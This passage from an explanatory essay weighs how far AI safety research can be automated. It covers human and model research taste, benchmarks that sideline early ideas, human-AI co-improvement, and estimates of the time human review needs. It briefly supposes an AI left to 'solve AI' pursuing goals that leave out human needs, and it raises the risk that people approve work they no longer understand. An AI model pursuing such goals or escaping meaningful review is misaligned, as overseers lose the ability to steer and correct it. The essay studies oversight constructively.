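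That judgement is hard to test, since people disagree too. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements they held with strong confidence after discussing them in pairs. The team then kept 92 comparisons with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and estimated human agreement on these at 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the human preference 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points, so it may not have been much better than guessing.

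Even the 77% measures agreement rather than correctness, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones turned out to be worthwhile. A referee could try to reward worthwhile research by asking several experts to discuss each claim, but their opinion would be fairly noisy.

### Ideas that lose at first

Research can also be worthwhile for reasons nobody can see yet. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became important for another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became part of the middle ear. An idea can be reused this way only if somebody keeps it alive while it looks uncompetitive. Judging research mainly by benchmarks makes that less likely, and they call this an exaptation tax.

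Their main example is the neural network. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, another technique, the support vector machine, did better on the benchmarks of the day, and many researchers moved to it. Neural networks won later, when faster chips, more data and better training methods became available. Machine translation followed a similar course. Researchers had tried neural approaches by 1997, but statistical systems with years of engineering behind them stayed ahead until the mid-2010s. AIs holding a contest at the time could have compared the methods fairly and reported, correctly, that the neural one lost.

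The history doesn't show how much benchmarks hold back good ideas, because it includes the neglected ideas that succeeded but not the far more numerous ones that benchmarks may have been right to discourage. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks is also mixed evidence. It didn't claim to beat existing methods, and a reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it anyway. Benchmarks also eventually confirmed that neural translation was better.

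Research agents could make the problem worse by concentrating on whatever already scores well. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic approach, and 95% of those for power seeking belonged to one family. The agents may have found what works, but this leaves few alternatives for later. Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks and add other ways to judge research, along with long-term funding and places to publish work that doesn't fit a standard comparison. In the contest, the referee could set aside part of the computing budget for losing methods and rerun them when the hardware or the available data changes. Saved code makes rerunning them easy, but it preserves only ideas that somebody has already turned into a working method.

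Lotfi and colleagues also argue that a builder can't always discover the right answers by collecting more data. This applies most strongly to safety, because people have to work out by deliberation what counts as "aligned" or "safe". Whether a photograph contains a boat, by contrast, doesn't depend on who is judging.

### How much to hand over

These limits are one reason to keep people involved in the research. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue for building AIs that work with people, instead of replacing them, to choose problems, build benchmarks, design experiments and analyze errors. They expect this to produce major new ideas sooner, because people and AIs are currently good at different things. They also think it would be safer, because people could steer the work at each step, while an AI left to "solve AI" might pursue a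 goal that leaves out human needs.

This position paper reports no experiment comparing the two approaches. Some support comes from AutoBenchmark, where detailed human direction produced harder tests. Li and colleagues conclude that people help most at the proposal stage, by choosing the material the agent works from. Weston and Foerster also suggest building new benchmarks to measure how well AIs collaborate, and these would need the same scrutiny as any others.

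There is good evidence on the other side as well. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, compared models with 24 human experts on eight machine-learning research problems. The models and the experts only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. The measure was

compute multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed

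to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, against the best expert attempt on each problem. It cost about a thirtieth as much per run. The leading models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, although their final scores, ignoring computing, have improved much more slowly.

Cost and speed strengthen the case for automation. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a human researcher, and their agents did no better when they started from human ideas. Carlsmith argues that if AIs speed up capabilities work while safety research is still limited by a small number of slow humans, there may not be enough time to make the resulting systems safe.

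Much of this evidence is compatible because it concerns different parts of research. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models fixed problems that were deliberately easy to check, and Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to raise. AutoBenchmark and the rejected conference papers tested whether an agent could decide what to measure or what would count as a good answer. For now, it makes sense to automate the search for methods and keep people in charge of the questions and the tests. The disagreement is over how long that division will last. Bowkis and colleagues describe a later stage in which agents invent the measures and assemble the safety assessments, while people oversee the work as a funding body reviews its grants. People would still have a say in everything, but they might no longer understand what they were approving.

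### What a person would still decide

In each round of the contest, a person would have at least six decisions to make. Some of the times below come from comparable work, and the others are rough guesses:

| Decision | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Which question to ask, and what a useful answer would change | 4 to 16 hours in a new field | Reading time that Jaffe and Sherburn paid experts for before each task |
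| Whether the test measures the right thing | About 1 hour for an existing benchmark, 30 hours to design and build a new task | 50 items at a minute each, as in Chen and colleagues' check; Jaffe and Sherburn's estimate per task |
| Which score, budget and rule for refutation to fix in advance | 1 to 2 hours | Guess |
| Whether the builder's labels are right | About 40 minutes | 250 of 5,000 photographs at ten seconds each |
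| Whether the surviving result matters | Days for each paper | Kirgis and colleagues' experience with expert reviews |
| Whether to continue, change the question or stop | 1 hour | Guess |

If an expert review takes two days, a round in a new field with an existing benchmark would take a person roughly three to five working days. Designing a new test would add about four more. For alignment research, people would also have to decide what the rounds together show about an AI's safety. There is no sensible estimate of how long that would take, because the decision gets harder with every paper that shares an assumption with the others.

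Agents produce results much faster than a person can review them. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, and one person spending two days on each would need nearly 13 years to review them all. Reviewing only the winning method for each of the ten failures would take 20 days, but then benchmark scores would determine which methods a person looked at.
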